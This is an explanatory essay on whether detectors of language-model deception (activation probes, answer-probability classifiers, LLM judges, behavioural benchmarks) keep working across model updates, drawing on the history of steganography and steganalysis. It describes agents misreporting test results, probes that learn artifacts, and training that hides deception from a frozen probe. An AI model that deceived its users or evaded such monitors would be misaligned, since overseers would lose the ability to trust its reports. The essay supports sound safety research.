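# Will detectors of AI deception keep working as models get more capable?

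## What is a deception detector, and when has it stopped working?

A deception detector is any procedure that scores a language model's output or internal state for deception. Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and companies now run them as agents that write code, search files and send messages for long stretches without supervision. People who rely on these agents often have little evidence of what an agent did beyond its own account. A detector could alert them when a deployed model deceives someone. It could also make testing before release more credible, because a model that deceives its examiners can pass a test of its goals that it should fail, as the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). Models change every few months, so it matters whether a detector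 that works on one model also works on the next.

Suppose a coding agent runs a program's tests, sees three fail, and tells its user that every test passed. This is a knowing falsehood, a statement the model makes while believing it false. Suppose instead that the agent reruns only the tests it expects to succeed and reports that every test in its last run passed, so that the user will think the program works. Nothing it wrote is false, but it is still deceiving the user. If the testing tool misprints a failure as a pass and the agent repeats the result in good faith, the user forms the same false belief, but the agent has made an honest error.

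*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Whether a statement is true does not determine whether the speaker is trying to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses "palter" to mean making a true statement in order to mislead. It also retells a story by Sartre in which a prisoner tries to send his guards the wrong way but names a hiding place that turns out to be the right one. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true.

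Many researchers try to detect knowing falsehoods because doing so requires no proof of intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, count a response as containing one when it asserts at least one statement that the model, given everything that came before the response, believes is false. This definition leaves out misleading truths, though Smith and colleagues point out that interrogation can help with some of these cases. If the coding agent is asked whether it ran the whole test suite, it must either admit that it did not or tell a plain lie. The definition also includes some speech that misleads nobody, such as a villain's lines in a story, and it presupposes a way to establish what a model believes, which is itself a hard problem.

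### Four kinds of detector

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) and at each layer of the network there is a long list of such numbers; call one list *h*. The simplest probe computes

score = *w*·*h* + *b*,

where *w* is a list of weights of the same length as *h* and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds *b*. A high score means "deceptive".

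To find *w* and *b*, the researcher records *h* for many responses and labels each one *y* = 1 if it is deceptive or *y* = 0 if it is honest. The usual method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise the sum of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] over all the examples. During the search, a deceptive example with too low a score moves *w* towards its activations, and an honest example with too high a score moves *w* away from its activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also describes a version without a search, in which *w* is the average activations of the deceptive examples minus the average of the honest ones.

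The examples usually come from models that researchers have told to lie. To train the "Did-You-Lie" probe in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to make a model answer honestly, lie and then confess, or lie and then double down. They ask the model which country a famous city is in, then ask whether it lied, and train the probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no". Hollinsworth and colleagues use a larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, and some of their probes read many layers and tokens at once.

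A second kind of detector uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Cooney and colleagues test one that follows a design Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2023. After a suspected lie, the detector asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie and records the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for each. A logistic classifier learns which patterns in the 50 differences go with lying. The arithmetic is the same as for a probe, with the differences in place of *h*. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a simpler baseline: they ask the model whether it responded truthfully and compare the log-probability of the reply admitting a lie with that of the reply denying it.

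Another language model can also read the transcript and judge whether the model lied. Cooney and colleagues give GPT-5.5 Pro the conversation and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. GPT-5.5 Pro then rates its confidence that the model lied on a scale from 0 to 10, and they count a rating of 8 or more as a detection. They remove the system prompt from the transcript because the judge could otherwise read the instruction to lie. Other monitors are given only what a model says and does, without the reasoning.

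Behavioural tests compare what a model says in one situation with what it says in another. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses about 1,500 human-written scenarios, each based on a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, along with two indirect yes-or-no questions, to check what the model believes and how consistently. A judge model translates the replies into positions on the proposition, and a program compares them. A statement under pressure that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while a belief that contradicts the facts counts only as an inaccuracy. Evasive replies count as neither honest nor lying. MASK mainly measures how often a model lies overall, so it differs from a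 detector that raises alarms on live traffic.

### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a response is flagged as deceptive. The threshold determines the true positive rate, which is the share of deceptive responses flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of honest responses flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Balanced accuracy at a given threshold is the mean of the share of deceptive responses flagged and the share of honest responses not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

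Researchers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. The measure is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can make a detector look better than it would be in use, where an alarm has to run at one particular threshold, usually a strict one. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified claims by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A few neutral turns with very high scores barely lower AUROC, but they push a strict threshold above the scores of most deceptive cases.

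How the threshold is set also matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, at the evaluation company Apollo Research, reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

Even an accurate threshold can give mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Take a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,094 flags, 95 are right, or 0.94%. The balanced accuracy of this detector is 97%, and nothing in that figure hints at a hundred false alarms for every true one. In general, if *π* is the share of responses that are deceptive,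 *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The false positive rate in this example would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the flags to be right. The severity of the problem in practice depends on *π*, which varies a great deal between settings. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 2.1% of the responses of GPT-5-thinking, a model from 2025. At that rate, about two out of three of the same detector's flags would be right. A weaker detector can still produce mostly false alerts at a similar rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector of agents that an attacker has taken over. It has an AUROC of 0.879 and gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs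 are attacks.

The detector in the example is still a good first filter if a slower check follows, because it cuts a million responses down to about ten thousand while keeping 95% of the deceptive ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting thresholds according to how much harmless traffic reviewers can handle. It also notes that coarse grading scales limit how low a judge's false positive rate can go. If 3% of honest transcripts receive the top grade, any threshold that flags anything will have a false positive rate of at least 3%.

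### Artifacts and required features

A detector can score very well on its test set while responding to the wrong feature. Interrogators look for stress in human suspects, and Smith and colleagues observe that this works to the extent that people are more stressed when they lie, although lying does not require stress. An interrogator who relies on stress will therefore miss a calm liar. Stress here is an artifact, meaning a feature that accompanies deception in the examples but isn't necessary for it. A required feature, by contrast, is one without which the deception could not happen.

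Fitting a probe can yield any direction *w* that separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones, whether or not it represents deception. If every deceptive example begins with an instruction to deceive and no honest one does, an activation direction that represents "the instructions call for lying" will separate them perfectly. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, note that the system prompt reveals the label in this way in the training data of several published probes. To find out what such probes had learned, they built cases in which truth and a suspected artifact would produce opposite rankings. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The reply "[11]" follows the instruction but is false, while "(13)" breaks it but is true. A probe that tracks truth should score "(13)" as more truthful, while one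 that tracks obedience will score "[11]" higher. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested ranked such pairs worse than chance.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* proposes that deception may require an internal representation of the truth that the model is concealing, because it cannot keep a false story consistent across many situations without one. Under the same argument, a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when someone asks whether it is misaligned, without any such representation. The proposal therefore covers strategic deception at most, and whether it holds even there is an empirical question.

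A detector can still be useful if it tracks an artifact that tends to accompany lying, rather than deception itself. Cooney and colleagues separate a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they will serve as one auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope" that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Any such artifact can serve the weak hope, but its link to deception may break without any warning in the detector's scores.

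### Frozen and refitted detectors

Three kinds of change can break a detector. First, the inputs may change, for example when a probe trained on short trivia answers has to score a coding agent's work over several hours. Second, the model may be updated or replaced by a more capable successor, and the new network may encode the same distinction along a different direction in its activations or lack the artifact the detector relied on. Third, training may reward a model for passing the detector. This can happen because the detector's score is part of the training signal, or through selection alone. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms favours honest models, but also models whose deception the detector misses. The closest precedent for this pressure to pass the detector is the long contest between people who hide messages in images and people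 who try to detect them.

For each of these changes, we can ask whether a frozen detector still works and whether a refitted one does, two questions that research often conflates. A frozen detector stays the same while the model changes, and a refitted detector is trained again on the current model using the same method. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) studied frozen probes by learning *w* and *b* from a base model's activations and applying them unchanged to the activations of an updated version. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, often made these probes perform worse. Probes trained afresh on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations but encoded differently. Refitting recovered only about half the loss in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*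 (2026). As a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Neither study's probes were trained to detect deception, but deception probes use the same arithmetic.

A result about one kind of detector is therefore weak evidence about the other. Cooney and colleagues trained their probes and their answer-probability classifier anew for every model they examined, so their findings across models apply to the recipe and don't show whether a probe from one model would work on its successor. Often the probe can't be reused at all, because *w* must have as many entries as *h*, and a network of a different width has activations of a different length. A judge that reads text is easier to carry over, and refitting it means rewriting its instructions, moving its cut-off or replacing the judge. Behavioural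 tests need refitting too. Smith and colleagues warn that a scenario that elicits deception from one model may elicit something quite different from another.

The mildest failure is when a detector still ranks cases correctly but its threshold no longer gives the intended error rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes for harmful requests, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then updated the models. In the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC, which measures ranking, moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. They count a probe as failing closed when its false positive rate at least doubles and as failing open when the rate falls by half or more. A detector fails more seriously when it no longer ranks cases correctly. Duan treats a fall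 of 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC under 0.70 as no longer usable. Training against a detector can also cause a failure that doesn't show in its scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) observes that a frozen probe's score can go down while the unwanted behaviour continues. The method of building a detector has failed only when a detector refitted to the current model also does little better than guessing.

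Resetting a detector's threshold requires only honest responses and their new scores, while refitting the detector requires new examples of the changed model deceiving, with reliable labels.

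## How did new hiding methods defeat detectors of hidden messages?

Steganography is hiding a message in an innocent-looking file, and steganalysis is trying to detect such files. Labelled examples are hard to get for deception but easy to make for steganalysis. A researcher runs a hiding program on an ordinary photograph (the cover image) to produce a stego image, the same photograph with a message hidden in it. The researcher knows for certain which image has the message, and a computer can make thousands of such pairs. If refitting a detector on fresh examples were enough to keep it working, we would expect refitting to succeed in steganalysis.

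Researchers usually describe the problem with a story about two prisoners who send each other pictures through a warden. The warden wins if he can tell that a picture contains a hidden message, even if he can't read it. Researchers normally assume, as cryptographers do, that he knows the hiding method and lacks only the prisoners' secret key. Designers of hiding methods publish their algorithms and designers of detectors publish the statistics they measure, so each side usually has a full description of the other's latest method.

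### Replacing the lowest bit

A grayscale image stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The last binary digit of this number, called the least significant bit (LSB), is 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd. The simplest hiding method, LSB replacement, overwrites this digit with one bit of the message, which changes the brightness by at most one step, too little for anyone to see. A pixel of 100 becomes 101 if the message bit is 1, and a pixel of 101 becomes 100 if the message bit is 0.

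The method moves pixels only within fixed pairs of values, such as 100 and 101 or 102 and 103, so a 100 can never become a 99. Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, based a test on this fact. Suppose the cover image has 700 pixels at 100 and 300 at 101. An encrypted message has about as many zeros as ones, so if every pixel carries a bit, about 350 pixels move up from 100 to 101 and about 150 move down from 101 to 100, leaving about 500 at each value.

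A chi-square statistic measures how far two counts *a* and *b* are from equality:

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*).

For the cover image this gives 400²/1000 = 160. Two counts that differ only by chance give about 1 on average, and a stego image with counts of 510 and 490 gives 0.4. The test adds up the statistic over all the pairs. A total close to the number of pairs means that the counts are as equal as coin tosses would make them. This is very unlikely in an untouched photograph, so the test flags images with a low total.

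Shorter messages weaken the sign. If only a tenth of the pixels, scattered at random, carry bits, the counts move from 700 and 300 to about 680 and 320, and χ² is still about 130. In *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, Westfeld extended the test by merging categories of pixel values, which let it detect messages of about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images. Other researchers detected much shorter messages by examining how the pairing affects neighbouring pixels.

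These detectors were robust because the asymmetry they measure is, in the terms of the previous section, a required feature of LSB replacement. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, observe that the detectors' accuracy depends only moderately on where the images come from. However, a message can be hidden without creating this asymmetry.

### Adding or subtracting one

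LSB matching removes the asymmetry with a small change to the method. The sender leaves a pixel alone if its last bit already agrees with the message, and otherwise adds or subtracts 1 at random. The recipient reads the last bits as before. But a pixel value of 100 can now become 99 as well as 101, so values move between pairs as well as within them.

Suppose that in the same image the values on either side, 99 and 102, occur 900 and 200 times. Hiding a message bit in every pixel leaves half the pixels unchanged, raises a quarter by one and lowers a quarter by one. The new count at 100 is 650, made up of 350 unchanged pixels, 225 raised from 99 and 75 lowered from 101. The new count at 101 is 150 + 175 + 50 = 375. These counts are still far apart (χ² is about 74), so the chi-square test classifies the image as an ordinary photograph.

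Designers soon began building hiding methods to withstand the chi-square attack. One of these, an algorithm called Hide, was presented at one workshop, and Westfeld attacked it at the next. Hide changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 1 each, so it can surround a single colour with up to 26 nearly identical ones, far more than a colour in a photograph usually has. *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* (2004) attacks another algorithm, this one meant to overcome tests on the histogram (the table of how often each pixel value occurs), and describes its work as part of a "recurrent alternation of improved embedding methods and successful attacks breaking these".

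Grayscale images were harder because they have no such range of colours to count. LSB matching does smooth the histogram, since each new count is half the old count plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A Fourier transform splits the histogram into waves of different frequencies *k*, and the smoothing multiplies each wave by cos²(π*k*/256), which barely changes the slowest waves and removes the fastest. But some photographs have smooth histograms to begin with, so the warden, who never sees the cover, can't tell from smoothness alone whether an image contains a message.

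Ker (2005), in *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images*, used two methods to detect LSB matching, which hides a message by randomly adding to or subtracting from pixel values. The first compares the image with a shrunken copy of itself. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the random adding and subtracting, so the copy's histogram indicates how smooth the original image's histogram was before the message was hidden. The second counts pairs of adjacent pixel values instead of single values. Ker found the new detectors far more reliable than earlier ones. But detecting LSB matching requires knowledge of what photographs normally look like, and Pevný and colleagues report that the accuracy of most such detectors varied a great deal from one image source to another.

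### F5 and the estimated original

There was a similar contest over JPEG files, the usual format for photographs on the web. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by 64 coefficients (the strengths of coarse and fine patterns in it) and rounds them. Jsteg, a program from 1993, replaced the lowest bits of the rounded coefficients with message bits. The chi-square test detected this, as it had detected replacement in pixels.

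Westfeld then designed a hiding method, F5, to escape the test he had helped invent. F5 changes a coefficient by moving it one step towards zero, so 3 becomes 2 and −3 becomes −2. Values no longer swap within pairs, so their counts don't even out. F5 also uses a code that carries more message bits per change, and it scatters the changes over the whole image.

Suppose a cover image has 5,000 coefficients equal to 0, 2,000 of size 1, 1,000 of size 2 and 500 of size 3, and that F5 reduces the size of one in five of the nonzero coefficients by 1. The stego image then has 5,000 + 400 = 5,400 zeros, 2,000 − 400 + 200 = 1,800 ones and 1,000 − 200 + 100 = 900 twos. An unaltered photograph with slightly less detail could have the same counts, so they reveal F5's changes only when compared with the counts for the original.

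Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea (2003), in *Steganalysis of JPEG Images*, found a way to estimate the original from the stego image alone. They decompressed the image, cut off a strip four pixels wide and compressed the rest again with the same settings. The new 8-by-8 blocks straddle the old ones, so the changes F5 made inside the old blocks largely wash out, and the new coefficients have nearly the same histogram as the cover's. If *β* is the share of nonzero coefficients that F5 changed, *h*(*d*) the estimated number of coefficients of size *d* in the cover, and *H*(*d*) the number in the stego image, then

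*H*(0) = *h*(0) + *βh*(1), and *H*(*d*) = (1 − *β*)*h*(*d*) + *βh*(*d* + 1) for *d* > 0.

The warden knows everything here except *β* and chooses the value that fits best. In the example, the zeros alone give *β* = (5,400 − 5,000)/2,000 = 0.2. A *β* near zero means F5 probably hasn't changed the image.

The attack depends on its estimate of the original, which can be wrong if someone saved the photograph as a JPEG at a different quality before using it as a cover. Cropping and recompressing then recovers the wrong histogram, and the detector can report a message where there is none. Fridrich and colleagues had to add a correction for such images. In F5, recipients skip zeros when they read a message, so whenever a coefficient shrank from 1 to 0, the sender had to embed that bit again and make further changes. A later variant, nsF5, partly remedied F5's weakness by using a code that avoids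 the repeats.

### HUGO and the detector's own features

By the late 2000s researchers were computing hundreds of measurements, called features, from each image and training a classifier on covers and stego images, instead of relying on a single statistic. The best-known features for detecting LSB matching came from Pevný and colleagues, who called them SPAM, for "subtractive pixel adjacency model". The noise on a camera's sensor is close to independent from pixel to pixel, but the camera then interpolates colours, filters and sharpens, which makes the noise in neighbouring pixels dependent. LSB matching adds noise without this dependence, and SPAM features use that difference to detect it.

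To detect LSB matching, SPAM subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, which removes most of the picture's content. A smooth run of pixels such as 100, 100, 101, 101 has differences of 0, 1, 0. If LSB matching changes the pixels to 101, 99, 101, 102, the differences become −2, 2, 1. SPAM estimates the probability of each difference given the two before it. It keeps only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 probabilities. It calculates one set for rows and columns and another for diagonals, for a total of 686 features.

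More features didn't always help. When Pevný and colleagues widened the range of differences in a simpler version that looked back only one step, the number of features rose from 162 to 578 and the detector got worse. They suspect the additional features carried little information and made the classifier harder to train. Looking back two steps instead of one improved accuracy on each of their image collections.

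HUGO, a hiding method from 2010, took features of this kind and used them against the detector. For each pixel, HUGO calculates how much a change of 1 would disturb the features, and treats the result as the cost *ρ* of changing that pixel. A coding algorithm then looks for a set of changes that spells out the message at the lowest total cost. In the ideal case, where each pixel has one possible change, the probability of changing it is

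*p* = e^(−*λρ*) / (1 + e^(−*λρ*)),

where the sender adjusts *λ* until the message just fits. With *λ* = 1, a pixel with a cost of 0.5 changes 38% of the time and a pixel with a cost of 5 changes 0.7% of the time. Cheap pixels are mostly in grass, gravel and other rough textures, and expensive ones are in clear sky. Methods that choose their pixels in this way are called adaptive.

*Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*, which introduced the hiding method HUGO, describes a feature set of more than ten million dimensions. No detector of the time could have used so many, because a classifier has to learn from examples which features matter, and it needs more examples as the number of features grows. The sender needs no training examples because he only compares one image's features before and after a change, so he can protect far more statistics than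 a detector can measure. On a standard collection of images, HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of security.

Retraining a classifier on HUGO's own stego images was no longer enough if it still used SPAM-like features, because HUGO was designed to leave those features almost unchanged.

### The BOSS contest

HUGO's three designers then held a public contest to break it. *Break Our Steganographic System* (Bas, Filler and Pevný, 2011) describes the contest, known as BOSS, which ran from September 2010 to January 2011. The designers published HUGO's program and a training collection of more than 9,000 cover images, so that contestants could make as many stego images as they liked. The test set had 1,000 grayscale images of 512 by 512 pixels. Roughly half hid a message of about 0.4 bits per pixel, and contestants had to identify which ones.

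The winning team, from Binghamton University in New York State, classified 80.3% of the test images correctly, while guessing would have scored about 50%. People who had HUGO's code and unlimited labelled examples could therefore clearly detect it within months of its publication. But the detector was not accurate enough for a warden checking a lot of mail. If it had the same error rate of about 20% on covers and stego images, and one image in a hundred hid a message, only about 4% of its flags would be right, by the formula for precision in the previous section.

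The organisers had also included some test images from a camera that wasn't used for any of the training images. The winners found that improvements on the training images didn't always carry over to the test images, an early sign of a problem that later researchers studied in controlled experiments.

### Rich models and neural networks

The Binghamton team won by measuring relationships between pixels that HUGO had not protected. HUGO chose where to hide changes using simple differences between neighbouring pixels, so edges, such as the outline of a roof, seemed like good places. But pixels along a straight edge are easy to predict from one another if the detector compares them in the right direction or uses more neighbours.

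*Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) developed this into a general method. The method predicts each pixel from its neighbours with dozens of different formulas, rounds each prediction error to one of five levels, and counts how often each sequence of four errors occurs. This gives 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences for each formula. After merging mirror images and other equivalent sequences, the full model has 34,671 features.

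A conventional classifier would have handled so many features poorly, so the group used an ensemble, in which many simple classifiers each use a random subset of the features and then vote. Fridrich and Kodovský tested the rich model on HUGO, another adaptive method and an efficient form of LSB matching. Accuracy rose as they added features but levelled off, so a bigger model of the same kind would not have closed the gap. In *Quantitative steganalysis using rich models*, Kodovský and Fridrich went on to estimate the length of the hidden message. Their system outperformed earlier ones across five hiding methods, including HUGO, LSB replacement and nsF5.

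Designers of hiding methods responded by changing how their methods choose which pixels to alter. The successor WOW favors a pixel only if it is hard to predict in every direction, so it tends to avoid edges as well as smooth areas such as sky. S-UNIWARD works similarly. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) compared these two with the newer HILL and MiPOD on variants of the usual test images, and found that their ranking depended on the image source. Detectors also began to exploit the way senders choose pixels. A warden who knows the sender's method can estimate from the stego image which pixels the sender probably changed, and give those more weight.

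Until the mid-2010s, people designed the features that detectors used, and computers learned only how to combine them. Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, dates the change to 2015, when a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the pixels, first performed nearly as well as rich models with an ensemble. Better networks overtook the older method over the next three years.

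The networks had to differ from those that recognise objects, because a hidden message is much fainter than the picture around it. Most began with fixed filters, and Yedroudj-Net, from 2018, took 30 of these from the rich model. One filter combines each pixel with its 24 nearest neighbours, using weights that sum to zero. A flat area or a steady gradient gives 0, while a single pixel that is 1 too bright gives −1. Designers also preferred to average neighbouring values, where an object recogniser would keep only the largest, because averaging preserves more of the weak signal. They avoided shrinking the image in the early layers.

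SRNet, also from 2018, dropped the fixed filters and learned everything from examples. Chaumont writes that fixed filters are probably necessary with only 4,000 pairs of cover and stego images, while SRNet needs more than 15,000 pairs and considerable skill to start the training well. In its designers' tests against S-UNIWARD, SRNet was wrong about 10% of the time on messages of 0.4 bits per pixel and about 30% of the time at 0.1, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Senders have started using neural networks too. Chaumont describes methods that train two networks against each other, one to hide messages and the other to detect them.

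Detectors' error rate against adaptive embedding in 2025 and 2026 depends on the length of the message and the source of the images, so no single figure describes it. Benchmark results from the end of the 2010s may also understate what a detector could achieve now. Newer hiding methods are not necessarily safer. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* examines neural networks that hide one whole picture inside another of the same size. It shows that a standard technique for separating mixed signals can easily identify the mixing, and that a few simple statistics of the separated parts distinguish images that contain a hidden picture from those that don't. However, these networks hide an enormous message, so the result is weak evidence about how well detectors would work against a sender who hides a few bits in carefully chosen pixels.

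### Targeted and universal detectors

The chi-square test and the attack on F5 are targeted detectors. Their inventors each studied one hiding method and found a quantity that the method was bound to change. Detectors that use SPAM, rich models or neural networks are often called universal, because they start from a general description of images and learn the rest from examples.

"Universal" usually describes the method for building a detector, not the finished detector. Pevný and colleagues showed that their features also work for JPEG images by building detectors for ten JPEG hiding algorithms. A classifier trained on images with messages hidden by one method may not recognise those made by another. A detector could be universal in a stronger sense if it learned only from covers, the images without hidden messages, and flagged whatever looked unusual. Rich features are poorly suited to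 this because each of the thousands of features carries a very weak signal, and without labels the detector can't separate the effect of a message from the ordinary variety of photographs.

Each of these detectors still works on the method it was built to detect. The chi-square test still catches full LSB replacement, but it failed because senders could switch to LSB matching, which it misses. Refitting the test would not have helped, because LSB matching doesn't produce the equal pairs that the test looks for. Detection recovered each time only because someone found a new statistic. This took several years for LSB matching in grayscale images, and a few months and a public contest for HUGO.

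Detectors also recovered only partially, and each new one took more resources. The chi-square test needs no training images and is almost never wrong about a photograph with a message bit in every pixel. SPAM needed 686 features and a trained classifier, the rich model needed 34,671 features, and SRNet needed more than 15,000 pairs of images. Even SRNet was often wrong about short messages hidden with adaptive methods. Senders also lost capacity. LSB replacement could hide a message bit in every pixel of an image, while HUGO hid less than half as much in the BOSS contest and was still caught about four times out of five.

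## Why do hidden-message detectors fail on data they were not trained on?

Researchers usually test a steganalysis detector on images from the same collection as its training images, with the same hiding method and message length. These conditions favour the detector, and a warden checking real mail can't count on them. The detector can then fail in two ways. In stego mismatch, the sender uses a hiding method or message length that was missing from the training images, perhaps deliberately. In cover-source mismatch, the photographs come from an unfamiliar camera or have gone through unfamiliar processing. This can happen without an adversary, for example when a phone maker changes how its cameras remove noise, much as an update to a language model can change the activations a probe reads.

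### An unfamiliar hiding method

In *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis*, Singh, Sur and Mitra (2021) measured stego mismatch with a neural network called M-CNet. They trained a separate copy on each of four adaptive methods from the generation after HUGO, then tested every copy on all four. All messages were 0.4 bits per pixel long, and all photographs came from the same collections. The error is 1 minus the balanced accuracy, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

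| Trained on | Error on WOW | Error on S-UNIWARD | Error on HILL | Error on MiPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 0.076 | 0.148 | 0.330 | 0.285 |
| S-UNIWARD | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| HILL | 0.163 | 0.276 | 0.139 | 0.216 |
| MiPOD | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.144 |

The version of M-CNet trained on WOW had an error of 0.076 on WOW and 0.330 on HILL. HILL is harder to detect, but a version trained on it had an error of 0.139, so more than half of the 0.330 comes from not having trained on HILL. The two methods make the same kind of small change to a pixel and differ mainly in which pixels they change. M-CNet has a component that focuses on regions likely to contain changes, so it may have learned where WOW hides its bits as well as what a hidden bit looks like. The experiment didn't test these separately.

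Training on MiPOD, the hardest of the four to detect, gave much more even results, with no error above 0.181, but the resulting detector's error on WOW was nearly twice that of the version trained on WOW. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why MiPOD was a good choice, because HILL is almost as hard and the version trained on HILL still had an error of 0.276 on S-UNIWARD.

Training a detector on messages of the wrong length seems to raise its error less than training it on the wrong hiding method. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, tested a detector built on rich models against the hiding method HILL at 0.4 bits per pixel. Its error was 24.4% when the training messages were the same length as the test messages, 28.5% when they were half as long and 28.2% when they were 50% longer.

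The M-CNet errors are also somewhat lower than a warden should expect, because Singh and colleagues' formula uses whichever threshold gives the lowest error on each test set. A warden can't find that threshold without knowing which images hide messages.

### An unfamiliar source of photographs

A camera sensor records light with small random errors, and a higher ISO setting amplifies them. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicking. Other software may then remove noise, sharpen edges or shrink the picture, and JPEG compression rounds the result. The sender hides the message after all this, so the processing changes the noise around the message but not the size of the message's own traces.

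A common sharpening method adds to each pixel some multiple of its difference from the local average. If noise has made a pixel 1 step brighter than its surroundings and the multiple is 1, the pixel ends up 2 steps brighter. Noise removal pulls the pixel back towards the average. A detector trained only on smoothed photographs can learn to treat a one-step difference as a sign of a hidden message. Sharpened photographs are full of such differences, so the detector may flag them even when they contain no message.

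The effect can be very large. In *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022) trained a modern image network to detect J-UNIWARD, a version of S-UNIWARD for JPEG files. They took photographs of the same scenes from one Canon camera, at one ISO setting, and processed them in several ways. When the training and test images were both processed with a demosaicking algorithm called PPG, the error was 1.5%. When the training images were demosaicked by simply averaging neighbouring pixels instead, the error on the PPG images was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

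Differences between cameras also mattered, though that experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of the camera from that of its ISO setting. A network trained on images from a high-quality Nikon had an error of 1.6% on that camera and 44.3% on the Canon. A network trained on Canon images had an error of 14.6% on the Nikon. Clean, easy images were therefore a poor training set for noisy ones. To isolate ISO, Giboulot and colleagues used photographs of the same scenes from a single Leica. On ISO 640 images, a detector trained at ISO 160 had an error 8.9 percentage points higher than one trained at ISO 640. Image content also had some effect. With camera and processing fixed, a network trained on smooth images such as skies lost up to 12.5 points on heavily textured ones.

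Changing even one setting in a photo editor can make a detector fail. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022), in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, varied only the strength of noise removal. A simple classifier trained on images without noise removal was wrong on 5% of similar images and on 77% of images with maximum noise removal, which is worse than the 50% error rate of random guessing. Small differences in how software writes JPEG files may also cause failures, a possibility that *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation* (2022) investigates.

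Given these results, the unfamiliar camera in the BOSS contest may not have been the main problem. *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2016) reports that this camera supplied 153 of the 1,000 test images. Giboulot and colleagues point out that those images had also been JPEG-compressed twice, while the others had been compressed once.

The organisers of two later contests, both called ALASKA, deliberately made their images diverse. Their collection includes photographs from 479 cameras, with ISO settings from 16 to 51,200 and many kinds of processing. Neural networks did very well in the contests and raised few false alarms, but cover-source mismatch is still a problem. Giboulot and colleagues used photographs from the same collection and found that networks trained on a single source fail badly on others.

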